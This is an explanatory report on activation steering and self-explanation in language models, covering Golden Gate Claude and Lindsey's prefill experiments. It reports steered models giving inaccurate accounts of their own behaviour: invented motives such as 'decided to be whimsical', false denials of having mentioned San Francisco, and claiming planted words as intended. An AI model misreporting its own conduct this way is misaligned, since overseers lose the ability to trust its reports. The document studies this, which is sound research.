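# How language models explain behaviour caused by activation steering: Golden Gate Claude and the experiments since

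## What is activation steering, and what counts as a confabulated explanation?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the intermediate results it computes between prompt and answer. The model's weights (the values set by training) and the user's prompt stay the same. Researchers use the method to test whether they understand some part of a model, and to push models towards or away from behaviours such as refusal or flattery. In the best-known case, in May 2024, Anthropic put a version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model online for 24 hours with one internal signal, for the Golden Gate Bridge, turned far up. Most of its answers drifted to the bridge. Anthropic said at the time that it had not retrained the model or given it hidden instructions to play a bridge.

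A steered model can still answer questions about itself. If a user asks why it keeps mentioning a bridge, it may offer a reason, describe itself as a bridge, insist that nothing is unusual, or write that something is interfering with it. The researcher knows what caused the behaviour, and so can judge whether the answer is right. Judging fairly requires knowing what steering does to a model and how a grounded report differs from a merely plausible one.

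### Tokens, layers and features

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

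h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(Norm(h_mid))

Here h is the vector for a token, attention brings in information from other tokens, the feed-forward component processes each token separately, and Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector once more and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Because each layer adds to the stream, anything a researcher adds at a middle layer stays in the stream and is passed to the later layers.

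No single number in the vector means much. The usual working assumption is that concepts correspond to directions, that is, to particular mixtures of many numbers, and that a model packs in far more concepts than it has numbers by using directions that barely overlap. Finding those directions takes a tool. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that breaks an activation into many parts, of which only a few are active at once. Its first layer turns the activation x into a long list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. Its second layer rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant b:

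x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

If every direction has length 1, training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), on the total activity of the features. The penalty keeps the number of active features small. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but an average of fewer than 300 were active on each token. The rebuilt activation accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the original.

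Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One of the 34 million features responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The label fits best when the feature is highly active. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the work, points out that Anthropic's own scoring rated the median text that activates the feature as irrelevant to the bridge. It accepts the label at very high activation, which is where steering puts the feature.

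### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

The simpler intervention adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the push and the number α, the steering strength, sets its size. Researchers commonly get v by averaging the model's activations over texts that involve a concept and subtracting their average over texts that do not, which gives a concept vector. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Claude models just before they answered the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the mean over 100 baseline words such as desks, gondolas and laughter. The subtraction removes what all such prompts have in common and leaves mostly what is particular to the word.

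Steering strengths from different papers are hard to compare because the papers scale their vectors differently. *Steering Awareness* (2025) builds each vector by subtraction, using 152 baseline words, and multiplies the result by the steering strength α without rescaling it, so the vector's original length varies from concept to concept. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) rescales its vector to length 1 before applying the strength. A strength of 4 can therefore add a vector of a different length in each paper.

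Clamping works on a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The researcher picks a value c and holds the feature there at every token, whatever the text. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves behind, replace the feature's value in the reconstruction with c, and put the error back unchanged. Everything except the one feature cancels out, which leaves

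x′ = x + (c − f(x))·d

Clamping, then, is also an addition along one direction, but the amount added depends on how active the feature already was.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose the residual stream held only three numbers and the bridge direction were d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Token A has the activation (3, 1, 0.5) and token B has (3, 4, 2). Multiplying each activation by d, number by number, and adding the results gives a reading of 1 for A and 4 for B. Here the reading stands in for the feature's value, which a real autoencoder computes with separate weights.

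| | Token A | Reading | Token B | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (3, 1, 0.5) | 1 | (3, 4, 2) | 4 |
| Add 5d | (3, 4, 4.5) | 6 | (3, 7, 6) | 9 |
| Clamp to 10 | (3, 6.4, 7.7) | 10 | (3, 7.6, 6.8) | 10 |

Adding a fixed vector moves both tokens by the same amount, so B still has more "bridge" than A. Clamping removes that difference. Neither operation changes the first number. If the model had stored the user's question there, the question would still reach the later layers. This is roughly why a moderately steered model can answer the question while also bringing up the bridge.

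In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues clamped features to values well beyond those in ordinary text. For example, they set the bridge feature to ten times the highest value it reached on the autoencoder's training data. They suspect that such extreme values are necessary because clamping changes only one feature, whereas several related features tend to fire together in ordinary text.

### Why one topic takes over, and why too much steering gives gibberish

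A model writes one token at a time, and Templeton and colleagues apply the clamp at every step and every position, including the tokens of the user's question. This makes words related to the concept somewhat more likely at each step. Once one of them appears, the model reads it as part of the text, and its tendency to stay on topic then reinforces the clamp. The clamp does not dictate particular words. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activations it is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum. A question about money and a request for a love story can therefore both lead to the Golden Gate Bridge, but in different ways.

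Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the probability of the steered concept climbs along an S-shaped curve as the steering strength rises, and that words outside the concept reach their highest probability at lower strengths than words inside it. The "sweet spot", as they call it, lies between the strength at which the concept takes hold and the strength at which a few tokens take over the output. Their experiments on eleven language models mostly followed the predicted curve. They also proved that steering always does some harm. Near zero strength, the model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with the square of the strength.

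The gibberish at very high steering strengths comes from the rescaling step. Adding 1,000d to the two toy tokens gives (3, 601, 800.5) and (3, 604, 802). Rescaling each to length 1 makes them nearly identical, at about (0.003, 0.60, 0.80), and shrinks the 3 that carried the question to almost nothing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, the scores for the next token converge on values that depend only on v and not on the prompt, so the same few tokens score highest at each step. Templeton and colleagues saw this in practice when they clamped features to about a hundred times their maximum and the model repeated a single token indefinitely. The text starts to degrade at much lower strengths. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) traces repetitive and halting text to activations that have drifted outside the range the model learned to handle.

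When steering is weak or badly matched, its failure is harder to notice. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. If a model denies that anything has altered its behaviour, the researcher therefore has to check that the steering did alter it before calling the denial false.

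### Confabulation in people

In neurology, confabulation means producing false memories without any intention to deceive. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for thirty years. When someone asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted, though they were his own. He had filled a gap with something that fitted what he still knew. The word now also applies to healthy people explaining their choices, and the standard example comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied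 its influence when the interviewer raised it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their choices often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, without access to the process that did cause it. A confabulation is a fluent explanation, given without intent to deceive, that does not reflect the real cause of the behaviour. Bortolotti refines this definition by locating the fault in the missing connection to the evidence, so a confabulator can be right by accident.

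### Why steering makes an explanation testable

The stockings study is open to dispute because nobody could observe what caused any single shopper's choice. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that position might have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who named another might have been partly right. They also conceded that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. Bortolotti suggests that the right-hand pair may somehow have looked brighter. A shopper who said "it was the brightest" would then have given the true reason for the choice and been mistaken only about the stockings. Or the shopper may have heard "why?" as a request for a justification. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that the usual reading confuses a mental process with its causes, and that introspection was only ever supposed to give access to the process.

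In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs, among them "ocean-moon", and were later asked to name a detergent. The researchers expected the pair to make more students answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when explaining their answers, and gave reasons such as liking the box. But if 10% would have given the expected answer without the cue, then the cue made no difference for about half of those who gave it, and the group result doesn't show which students those were.

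Experiments on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, come closer to a clean test. *A little history goes a long way*, a history of consciousness research, describes experimenters who showed the command "stand up" to one patient's right hemisphere alone. The patient stood. When the experimenter asked why, the left hemisphere, which controlled speech, answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." The experimenters could call this answer wrong because they had caused the action themselves, in this person and on this occasion.

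Steering gives that advantage on every trial. The researcher can run the same prompt with and without the vector, and can remove chance by having the model take the most probable token at each step. *From Behavior to Mechanism* does this, so any difference between two outputs is due to the steering strength α alone, and the run at α = 0 is the control. A researcher cannot return a shopper to the moment before the choice and rearrange the stockings. With steering, the researcher can also swap one concept for another and check whether the explanation changes too.

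A steered model's explanation can fairly be judged by whether it leaves room for an outside influence or instead gives a motive that played no part in the behaviour. The model need not report that somebody added a vector at layer 40. Either kind of explanation can be fluent. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested language models on compiler optimisation and on tuning the settings of training runs. Where the causes were hard to observe, the models often chose actions that worked but gave coherent, mistaken explanations of why they worked.

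Even when researchers know which vector they added, confabulation can be hard to identify. The vector may have meanings for the model besides the intended one, as Lindsey acknowledges. Also, a model asked "why did you write that?" may, like Bortolotti's shopper, justify the text without trying to explain how it came about. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question like this is weaker evidence of confabulation than a wrong answer to a clear one, such as whether anything has altered the model's processing.

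### Four conditions for a grounded self-report

When a model describes its own state correctly, the description may or may not depend on that state. Lindsey sets four conditions that a description must meet to count as introspective awareness.

First, the description must be accurate. A model fails this requirement if it claims to know a fact it does not know, or if it misdescribes the method it used to do a sum.

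The second condition, grounding, requires that the description depend causally on what it describes, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model may correctly call itself a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, and still fail this condition, because it learned the phrase in training and would produce it without using any information about its own construction. Steering is a good way to test for grounding because researchers can change the internal state and check whether the description changes too.

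Internality requires that the model's internal state influence its report through a route inside the model, not through its visible output. In Lindsey's example of failure, a model steered to obsess over a concept may recognise the obsession from its own first few sentences, as any reader of the transcript could. To avoid this problem, experimenters can check whether the model reports the influence before the concept appears in its text.

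The last condition, which Lindsey calls metacognitive representation, is the hardest to pin down. The model must register something about its state, for instance that it is having a thought about love, before or while it puts that into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates the neurons that drive a model to write "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", and the stimulation fills in the next word. The sentence is true and depends on the internal state, and the influence did not pass through earlier text, but the model need not have recognised the state until it wrote the word. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought. An impulse to write "love" does not by itself produce "yes", so a correct answer needs a further step. This evidence is indirect, and Lindsey says that the experiments do not demonstrate the representation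 itself.

Researchers disagree over what makes a self-report introspective. As Lindsey recounts the debate, Comșa and Shanahan require that the report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the state it describes. A model could meet this standard by reading its own transcript and drawing the right conclusion. Song and colleagues object that an outsider with the same transcript could do as well, and they want introspection to mean an advantage that outsiders lack. Lindsey agrees with them. The stricter view is more useful for steered models, because any reader can spot a fixation within a few lines, so a model could pass the looser test just by reading its own output competently. In this report, "introspective access" means that a self-report depends directly on the internal state and does not rely on the visible output.

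### What a steered model can say about itself

An invented reason is a motive that a model makes up for words the steering caused. In one of Lindsey's tests, a Claude model accepted a word that the experimenter had planted in its reply, then made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Such a reason is not grounded, because a grounded explanation must depend on the thing it describes, and the motive never existed. This is true even though the reason may well change with the steering, since a different concept needs a different explanation.

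A model can invent an identity for itself as well as a reason for its actions. With the bridge feature clamped at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This may be easier than inventing a reason. The clamped feature can complete a sentence that opens with "I am", much as the stimulated neurons supplied "love", but a reason has to connect the concept to the rest of the conversation.

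A denial is a statement by the model that nothing unusual is happening. The same statement is true without steering and false with it. A false denial can occur because the change wasn't represented anywhere the model could use when answering, or because training favours denial regardless of the model's activations. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires examining the activations.

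The last possibility is that the model reports interference, as one of Lindsey's models did under steering when it said "I notice what appears to be an injected thought". Of the four, only this one could meet all of Lindsey's conditions, so it needs the most checking. The model may be inferring the interference from its own output, or it may be following a suggestion in the prompt, since Lindsey's prompt told the models that a researcher would inject thoughts on half of the trials. Runs without steering show how often a model makes the claim when it is false.

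A model's report of interference can be right in one part and confabulated in another. It may be right about detection (the claim that something has altered its processing) but only guess at identification (naming the concept). Even when both are correct, the descriptive details may be made up. One Claude model called an injected concept "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such phrases may be embellishments that the prompt's wording encouraged.

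## What did Golden Gate Claude say about its own fixation?

Anthropic's researchers first turned up the bridge feature to check that they had labelled it correctly. A feature can be active whenever the bridge comes up and still have no influence on what the model writes. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, compared the test to stimulating a nerve that you think controls the arm and seeing whether the arm moves. He was speaking to the journalists Roose and Newton (2024) on their podcast episode *Google Eats Rocks, a Win for A.I. Interpretability and Safety Vibe Check*. With the feature clamped at the tenfold setting, the researchers asked the model "what is your physical form?", a question with no link to San Francisco.

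Anthropic published Claude 3 Sonnet's answers to a question about its physical form, with and without steering. The model normally replied along the lines of "I have no physical form, I am an AI model". With the Golden Gate Bridge feature clamped, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself". Of all the published material on Golden Gate Claude, this pair comes closest to a controlled experiment, since only the feature changed, but it covers just one question.

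Later that week Anthropic put a steered version on its public chat site, where users could switch to it by clicking a bridge logo. Anthropic warned them that it might behave in "unexpected—even jarring—ways".

Golden Gate Claude had no system prompt (hidden text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages). Roose pointed out that a ChatGPT user could get a very similar answer by typing an instruction to act like the bridge. A model given that instruction could find the cause of its behaviour by rereading its input, but Golden Gate Claude had no such text. Batson compared the clamp to an electric shock that makes a muscle twitch, as opposed to a request to move your arm. A correct explanation would have had to come from some trace of the clamp inside the model, or from an inference about its own strange output.

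The clamp left much of the model working. Batson called the answers "a mélange of ordinary Claude" and "extra bridgeness". When one user asked for its favourite Aesop's fable, it described the bridge, but it answered normally when the same user asked for its favourite Bible verse, saying that as an artificial intelligence it had none. Asked how to hotwire a car, it refused as usual and then offered photographs of the bridge. Some users thought Anthropic had set the clamp too high. Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions, *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, quotes one who complained that the model misread questions and wished for a slider. Anthropic's announcement of the demo doesn't give the clamp's strength, so the public version may not have used the research paper's tenfold setting.

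### One conversation from start to finish

*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) is a whole conversation with the demo, saved on 24 May 2024. After every reply but the last, Anthropic's chat page added a notice that Golden Gate Claude is an experimental model and that nobody should expect "reasonable" responses from it. The notice could be mistaken for the model's own admission that something is wrong with it, but the wording is identical all 14 times and refers to "our recent interpretability research". The same notice also follows a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, saved from a separate conversation. In its own 15 replies to riceissa, the model never mentions an experiment.

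The conversation opened with the model welcoming the user to the Golden Gate Bridge on a beautiful spring day. When the user asked who it was, it said that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, that it had no physical form and lived "in the cloud as computer code", and that it was "particularly fascinated" by the bridge. The same feature had produced "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" in the laboratory, but in this chat the model still identified itself as Claude. The wording of the question may explain the difference, because an assistant learns a standard answer to "Who are you?" in training, while a question about physical form prompts it to name an object. The clamp may also have been weaker in the demo, or the difference may be chance.

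Next the user asked why it was obsessed with the bridge. "I'm not actually obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge," it replied, adding that as an AI it had no fixations and that its role was to provide information about notable landmarks. But it had called itself fascinated one reply earlier, and the role was made up, since Claude is a general assistant and nobody had asked it about landmarks. The denial resembles its answer about Bible verses, in which it also said that, as an AI, it didn't have such a thing. An unsteered Claude could truthfully have given the same answer.

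The user then asked why it kept mentioning the bridge. The model's reply began "You're absolutely right, I don't actually keep mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge", though the user had not said that. The model called the impression an illusion and claimed that its first reply had not mentioned the bridge and had "only described views of the iconic bridge". It also gave a motive, saying that when the user asked who it was, it had "decided to be whimsical and pretend I was in San Francisco".

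This is wrong even as a summary of the chat. The opening greeting had placed the model at the bridge, but when the user asked who it was, it placed itself in the cloud. The model had therefore made up a reason for something and attached it to the wrong reply. Later it wrote that it had no control over "what part of the images represent San Francisco", and in the next sentence that it could certainly stop mentioning the bridge. The remark about control is closer to the truth than anything else in the reply. But nobody had mentioned images, and the model took the remark back at once, so this looks like a confabulation that was right by accident, which Bortolotti's account allows for.

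The user then tested the offer with a game in which the model was not to mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for ten replies. The model accepted, but used a forbidden name when it promised not to mention "the iconic San Francisco bridge". When the user asked how it was doing, its reply avoided both names but mentioned low fog and marine winds. When the user asked again who it was, it said it could "digitally recreate the iconic San Francisco landmarks" and that it would try to say this without mentioning "the massive bridge".

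The user declared the game lost. The model agreed that it "couldn't resist mentioning the famous city", and promised in the same sentence to stop avoiding the subject and to be more obedient. In the second round, the user asked the model where it was located. The model replied that it could not say because that would involve discussing the bridge, and it offered the orange colour and the churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. When the user asked why it had mentioned San Francisco, it answered, "I haven't actually mentioned San Francisco in this round yet," although its previous reply had named the city. The user explained that even a denial counted as a mention. The model conceded that avoiding the bridge was "harder than I expected".

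In the last round the user asked again where it was located. The model said it was on the Pacific coastline, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. When the user pointed this out, the reply opened with a stage direction, "laughs heartily", and continued, "I clearly cannot resist mentioning the iconic Golden Gate Bridge." The model said that since it could not avoid the bridge, it would embrace it, and that it would "never get tired of admiring her beauty".

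### Denials after "why?", admissions after "you lose"

In this conversation, the model denied the fixation twice, admitted it, denied it again and then admitted it twice more. If Anthropic clamped the feature in the demo as its research paper describes, the cause of the fixation was the same at every reply, but the user's messages changed. All three denials followed a question that began or continued with "why", and all three admissions followed a flat statement that the model had just named the forbidden thing. The sample is small, but this is the pattern to expect if the model was fitting its self-description to what the user had just written.

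The closing "cannot resist" is harder to judge because it is correct, as the model had lost every round. But anyone who read the transcript would have reached the same conclusion, so the model could have written this from the chat alone, without any access to the clamp. It also said that the bridge "truly is an amazing sight that demands attention", which is the sort of motive a person would give for going on about a favourite subject. People also say "I couldn't resist" when they have given in to a temptation they rather enjoyed, and the game had set a joking tone. A model reporting that something was forcing the topic on it might use the same words, and the two cannot be told apart from the transcript.

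### Errors that the model caught by itself

In riceissa's chat, the model mostly admitted failure when the user pointed it out. Other people posted replies in which the model caught an error unprompted. Roose described a screenshot of its reply to a question about the Rwandan genocide. The model wrote that the genocide had taken place in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1937, then added "(False)" and "This is obviously incorrect." Roose thought the model seemed to know that it was "overly obsessed" without understanding why.

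Batson gave a more modest explanation, that Claude "is constantly reading what it has said so far and reacting to that." The clamp pushed San Francisco and 1937 into the sentence. The model then processed that sentence together with the question, and what it had learned about Rwanda, which the clamp had not erased, made a correction likely. All of this could happen without the model detecting the clamp. "This is obviously incorrect" is a statement about Rwanda, not the model, and any well-informed reader could have made it.

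Golden Gate Claude's corrections did not last. When one user asked who Modi was, the model said he was the President of the United States. It then wrote "Actually, that's incorrect" and called him President of India (he is the prime minister). It went on to say that he had governed the San Francisco area while the bridge was being built and had lost a presidential election to Franklin Roosevelt. Another user, who had asked about Apple, got a reply that began "I got turned around there" and promised "the real deal", then said that Apple had started in 1937 and had originally made products like the Golden Gate Bridge. "I got turned around there" is about as close as the model comes in these replies to an unprompted apology for its own conduct, and it did not explain what had caused the confusion.

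One striking report is a user's description rather than a saved chat. The user promised the model a reward for leaving the bridge out, or threatened severe punishment for mentioning it, and told it to evaluate itself as it wrote. On subjects far from bridges, such as building a PC, it managed with perhaps one reference to the bridge. When the user asked for the countries of the European Union, it listed counties around the bridge, recognised that it had failed, tried again and failed again, "over and over". The user found it "very lucid" and compared it to an addict, despite disliking descriptions of language models in human terms.

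The user observed the model retrying and failing, which agrees with riceissa's game and the answers about Modi and Apple, where recognising the error also did not remove it. The lucidity and the suffering in that account are the user's interpretation. The user had also told the model to evaluate itself and set a penalty for failure, so a stream of self-criticism was to be expected. Later experimenters measured self-correction under steering with proper comparison runs, and their results are a better guide to how often it happens without being requested.

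Anthropic's researchers saw the same mixture when they steered a different feature. According to Mowshowitz's roundup, they forced a feature for slurs to be active, and Claude alternated between using slurs and writing how horrible it was that it was using them, which the researchers found unnerving. Mowshowitz had not predicted this but thought it made sense given how the company had trained the model, since the feature would produce the slurs and the model's training would make it disapprove once they appeared. This goes a step beyond the Rwanda correction because the model is commenting on its own conduct, though it could still do so by reading its own output.

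Astral Codex Ten's *Links for May 2024* (2024), a blog post, called another user's experiments "kind of scary" because the model seemed to have flashes of insight and to be "realizing" that something was wrong. The blogger's quotation marks around "realizing" are sensible, because the problem was visible in the text and the model was noticing what its readers had already noticed.

### False facts and false accounts of itself

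Many of the answers people shared were fluent but false, and were not self-reports. When one user asked who Michael Jackson was, the model replied that he was born in San Francisco in 1927 to German immigrants, rose to fame after the bridge opened in 1937 and died in 1963. Jackson was actually born in Indiana in 1958 and died in 2009. Another reader noticed that the model gave the 1927 date before mentioning the bridge, and wondered whether it had already chosen a birth date to suit a story about the opening.

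That would be remarkable planning, but the dates may have a simpler explanation. The bridge feature lies close to features for other things connected with San Francisco, and Anthropic lists Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo* among them. Steering towards the bridge may well make San Francisco and the early twentieth century more likely as a setting for anything, so the dates would fit the bridge without any planning. One answer is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

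Either way, the biography is an invented fact about the world, which anyone can check in an encyclopaedia, and it doesn't explain why the model wrote it. "I decided to be whimsical" is an invented account of the model's own motive, which only someone who knows what Anthropic did can check. A single reply can contain both kinds of claim. The model told riceissa that it had only described views of the bridge and had then decided to be whimsical. The user could check the first claim by scrolling up. The second is false because the subject kept coming back due to a clamp, not a decision.

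UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* describes how a lab member collected exchanges with Golden Gate Claude, some their own and some from X. The lab member presented them as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia, and asked Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, for a diagnosis. Opus reported confabulation, by which it meant false memories and beliefs of any kind. It also listed perseveration (returning to one subject whatever the question), a lack of insight, and fluent, grammatical speech with wrong but related words. It suggested two forms of dementia.

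Opus's diagnosis describes the transcript fairly well, and the perseveration is hard to dispute, but it is weak evidence about self-report. Opus was told that it was reading a dementia patient, so it was almost certain to diagnose dementia, and "confabulation" in this broad sense fits the Jackson biography as well as the whimsy. Opus based the lack of insight on the patient's belief that it had the physical form of the bridge, but in riceissa's conversation the model twice called itself an AI with no physical form. Had the lab member picked that chat, Opus would have needed other evidence for a lack of insight.

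### Sorting the replies

The table sorts the statements by the four kinds of self-report (invented reasons, invented identities, denials and reports of interference) and adds two kinds of remark that fit none of them.

| Kind of statement | Example | Source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | Its physical form is the bridge | Anthropic | False of any language model |
| Invented reason | "decided to be whimsical" | riceissa | Anthropic has disclosed the real cause |
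| Denial | Had not mentioned San Francisco this round | riceissa | Read the previous reply |
| Report of interference | None | | |
| Admission of failure | "cannot resist" | riceissa | Read the chat: correct |
| Correction of a fact | "This is obviously incorrect" | Roose and Newton | General knowledge: correct |

Golden Gate Claude described itself correctly only where a reader could have done the same from the text. When the right answer depended on the cause of its behaviour, its answer was wrong. This is weak evidence against introspective access in this model, because nobody in the saved exchanges asked whether something had altered its processing. The question "Why are you obsessed?" assumes the obsession and invites either a justification or a protest. Researchers later asked Claude 3 Sonnet about interference under much better conditions.

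Even without steering, Claude's answers about what it is are not a direct report of its internal workings. Roose mentioned a feature that becomes active when someone asks Claude what is going on in its head, and that also responds to text about ghosts, souls and angels. Batson suggested that this might reflect the model's knowledge that it is some kind of immaterial being. Another reader of the research, quoted in Mowshowitz's roundup, found that one of the top features on questions about the assistant itself concerns fictional characters who become aware that they are fictional. Anthropic's researchers also included a feature for inanimate objects with desires or sentience among those that represent the model itself. These are scattered observations, and an active feature does not dictate the answer. But if Claude's ordinary talk about itself already draws on stories of spirits and of objects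 that come to life, claiming to be a bridge is not so far from what it would write anyway.

### How far the transcripts can be trusted

People kept the chats that amused or disturbed them. The lab member at UCSF curated examples, Roose described favourite screenshots, and users had little reason to post an ordinary answer that didn't mention the bridge. Stephen Casper, a critic whom the roundup quotes at length, accused Anthropic of "showing off lots of cherry-picked examples" in the research paper. One of the researchers told Mowshowitz that the examples were not cherry-picked and pointed to the 3,000 randomly chosen features that the company had published. That is a fair answer about the feature labels, but users selected the chats, so the share of Golden Gate Claude's replies that contained a denial, an apology or an invented motive is unknown.

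The chats also lack a comparison. To show what the clamp contributed to riceissa's conversation, the same 14 messages would have to be sent to the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the behaviour might well have appeared anyway, since a model can easily name San Francisco while agreeing not to, and an agreeable model says "you're absolutely right" even without the clamp. It would help even more to give an unsteered model the steered replies as though it had written them, then ask why it kept mentioning the bridge. If it also claimed to have been whimsical, the clamp would have contributed to that explanation only by producing the replies. Chat models normally pick their words partly at random, so each question needed to be asked many times, but users asked only once or twice. They also knew they were talking to Golden Gate Claude, so their questions were often leading.

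This evidence comes from one feature in one model at one unpublished setting, and outsiders can't run the missing comparisons. The demo is gone, and Anthropic has never released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet. It also did not disclose which middle layer it steered, according to dlouapre, who built a similar demo around the Eiffel Tower. That demo steers a feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model from Meta with 32 layers. A copy like this lets anyone ask a steered model about its fixation as often as they like, with the vector on or off, but the answers will come from Llama rather than Claude.

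## Why does a model claim a planted word as its own choice?

Golden Gate Claude's clamp was active both while the model wrote about the bridge and while it explained why, so nobody could tell whether "I decided to be whimsical" was based on the chat or on the model's internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by the Anthropic researcher Lindsey, describes an experiment that separates the two. The experimenter writes a word into the model's reply and, on some trials, also adds that word's concept vector to the activations preceding the word. The experimenter then asks the model whether it meant to say the word.

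Golden Gate Claude partly inspired the study, according to Transformer's news article *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*. A user had asked the demo for an apple pie recipe that left out the bridge. After a few steps, the model wrote that the "iconic orange bridge" would appear after 30 minutes of baking. It broke off with "Whoops, let me start over" and said it could not picture making an apple pie without the bridge. Lindsey wondered whether a model that recognises its own odd output can also detect the process that led to it.

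### A word the model did not choose

The experimenter writes most of the conversation in advance. The user's first message is "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below", with an instruction to answer immediately. The line is an everyday sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." The experimenter then fills in the model's reply with a single unrelated word, such as "bread". This word is a prefill, which appears in the conversation as the model's own words. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model's answer to this question is the first text it writes itself, and it normally says the word was an accident.

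The answer "accident" is correct that the model did not intend the word, but less accurate about whether the model produced it. Both options in the question assume that it did, so even this answer attributes to the model a slip it never made.

The model could reach its answer in two ways. It could reread the text and judge that "bread" has little to do with a crooked painting, as any reader would. Or it could consult its own earlier predictions, which a reader of the text doesn't have. A language model predicts the next token at every position, including the one where its reply is about to begin. The experimenter discards that prediction and inserts "bread", but the activations behind it remain available to all later tokens. Lindsey calls these earlier predictions the model's "intentions", and a model that consulted them would be using introspective access. The model could also mix the two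 methods in many ways.

To find out which activations matter, Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the tokens of the painting sentence, leaving the text unchanged. Since a model processes tokens in order, this resembles a case in which the model was already thinking of bread as it read the sentence. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, became more likely to say that it had meant to write "bread", so it was not judging by the text alone.

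### Fifty pairs and four ways to run them

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and planted word. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer claimed the word or disowned it. The apology rate is the share of answers that disowned the word. Lindsey measured it with no vector, with the vector for the planted word, and with the vector for some other random word. The last condition tests whether any disturbance would make the model more willing to accept the word.

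The matching vector reduced apologies significantly, but only within a range of layers, and the effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model. Lindsey also asked the model to copy out the sentence, to check that the vector had not simply overwritten what the model had read.

A further control moved the vector to the user's follow-up question, after the planted word, and apologies did not fall similarly. If the vector worked by making the model more likely to talk about bread, it should have worked at least as well there, right before the answer. The concept had to be present before the word appeared. The result is also easier to interpret than anything from Golden Gate Claude, because the experimenter was no longer adding a vector while the model explained itself.

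The vector had no such effect at a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, although that layer worked best in the same paper's test of whether models notice an "injected thought". Lindsey thinks the difference suggests that models have several separate mechanisms for reporting on themselves.

The study tested nine Claude models, including Claude 3 Sonnet. For each model, Lindsey took the largest fall in apologies at any layer and steering strength, compared with the no-vector or random-word condition, whichever had fewer apologies. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest falls, and many of the others showed some. The small falls are weak evidence. If a model's true apology rate were 80%, a measurement on 50 pairs would typically be off by about 6 percentage points by chance, and picking the largest fall from many settings tends to favour lucky results. The effect in Opus 4.1 is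 more convincing because it was concentrated in one range of layers.

### The short story that explained "bread"

Lindsey published two examples in which Opus 4.1 disowned the planted word without the vector, but claimed it and made up a reason for it with the vector. In one, the model confidently gave a plausible reason. The other is the example with the painting and the bread, and the essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* prints the model's answer in full.

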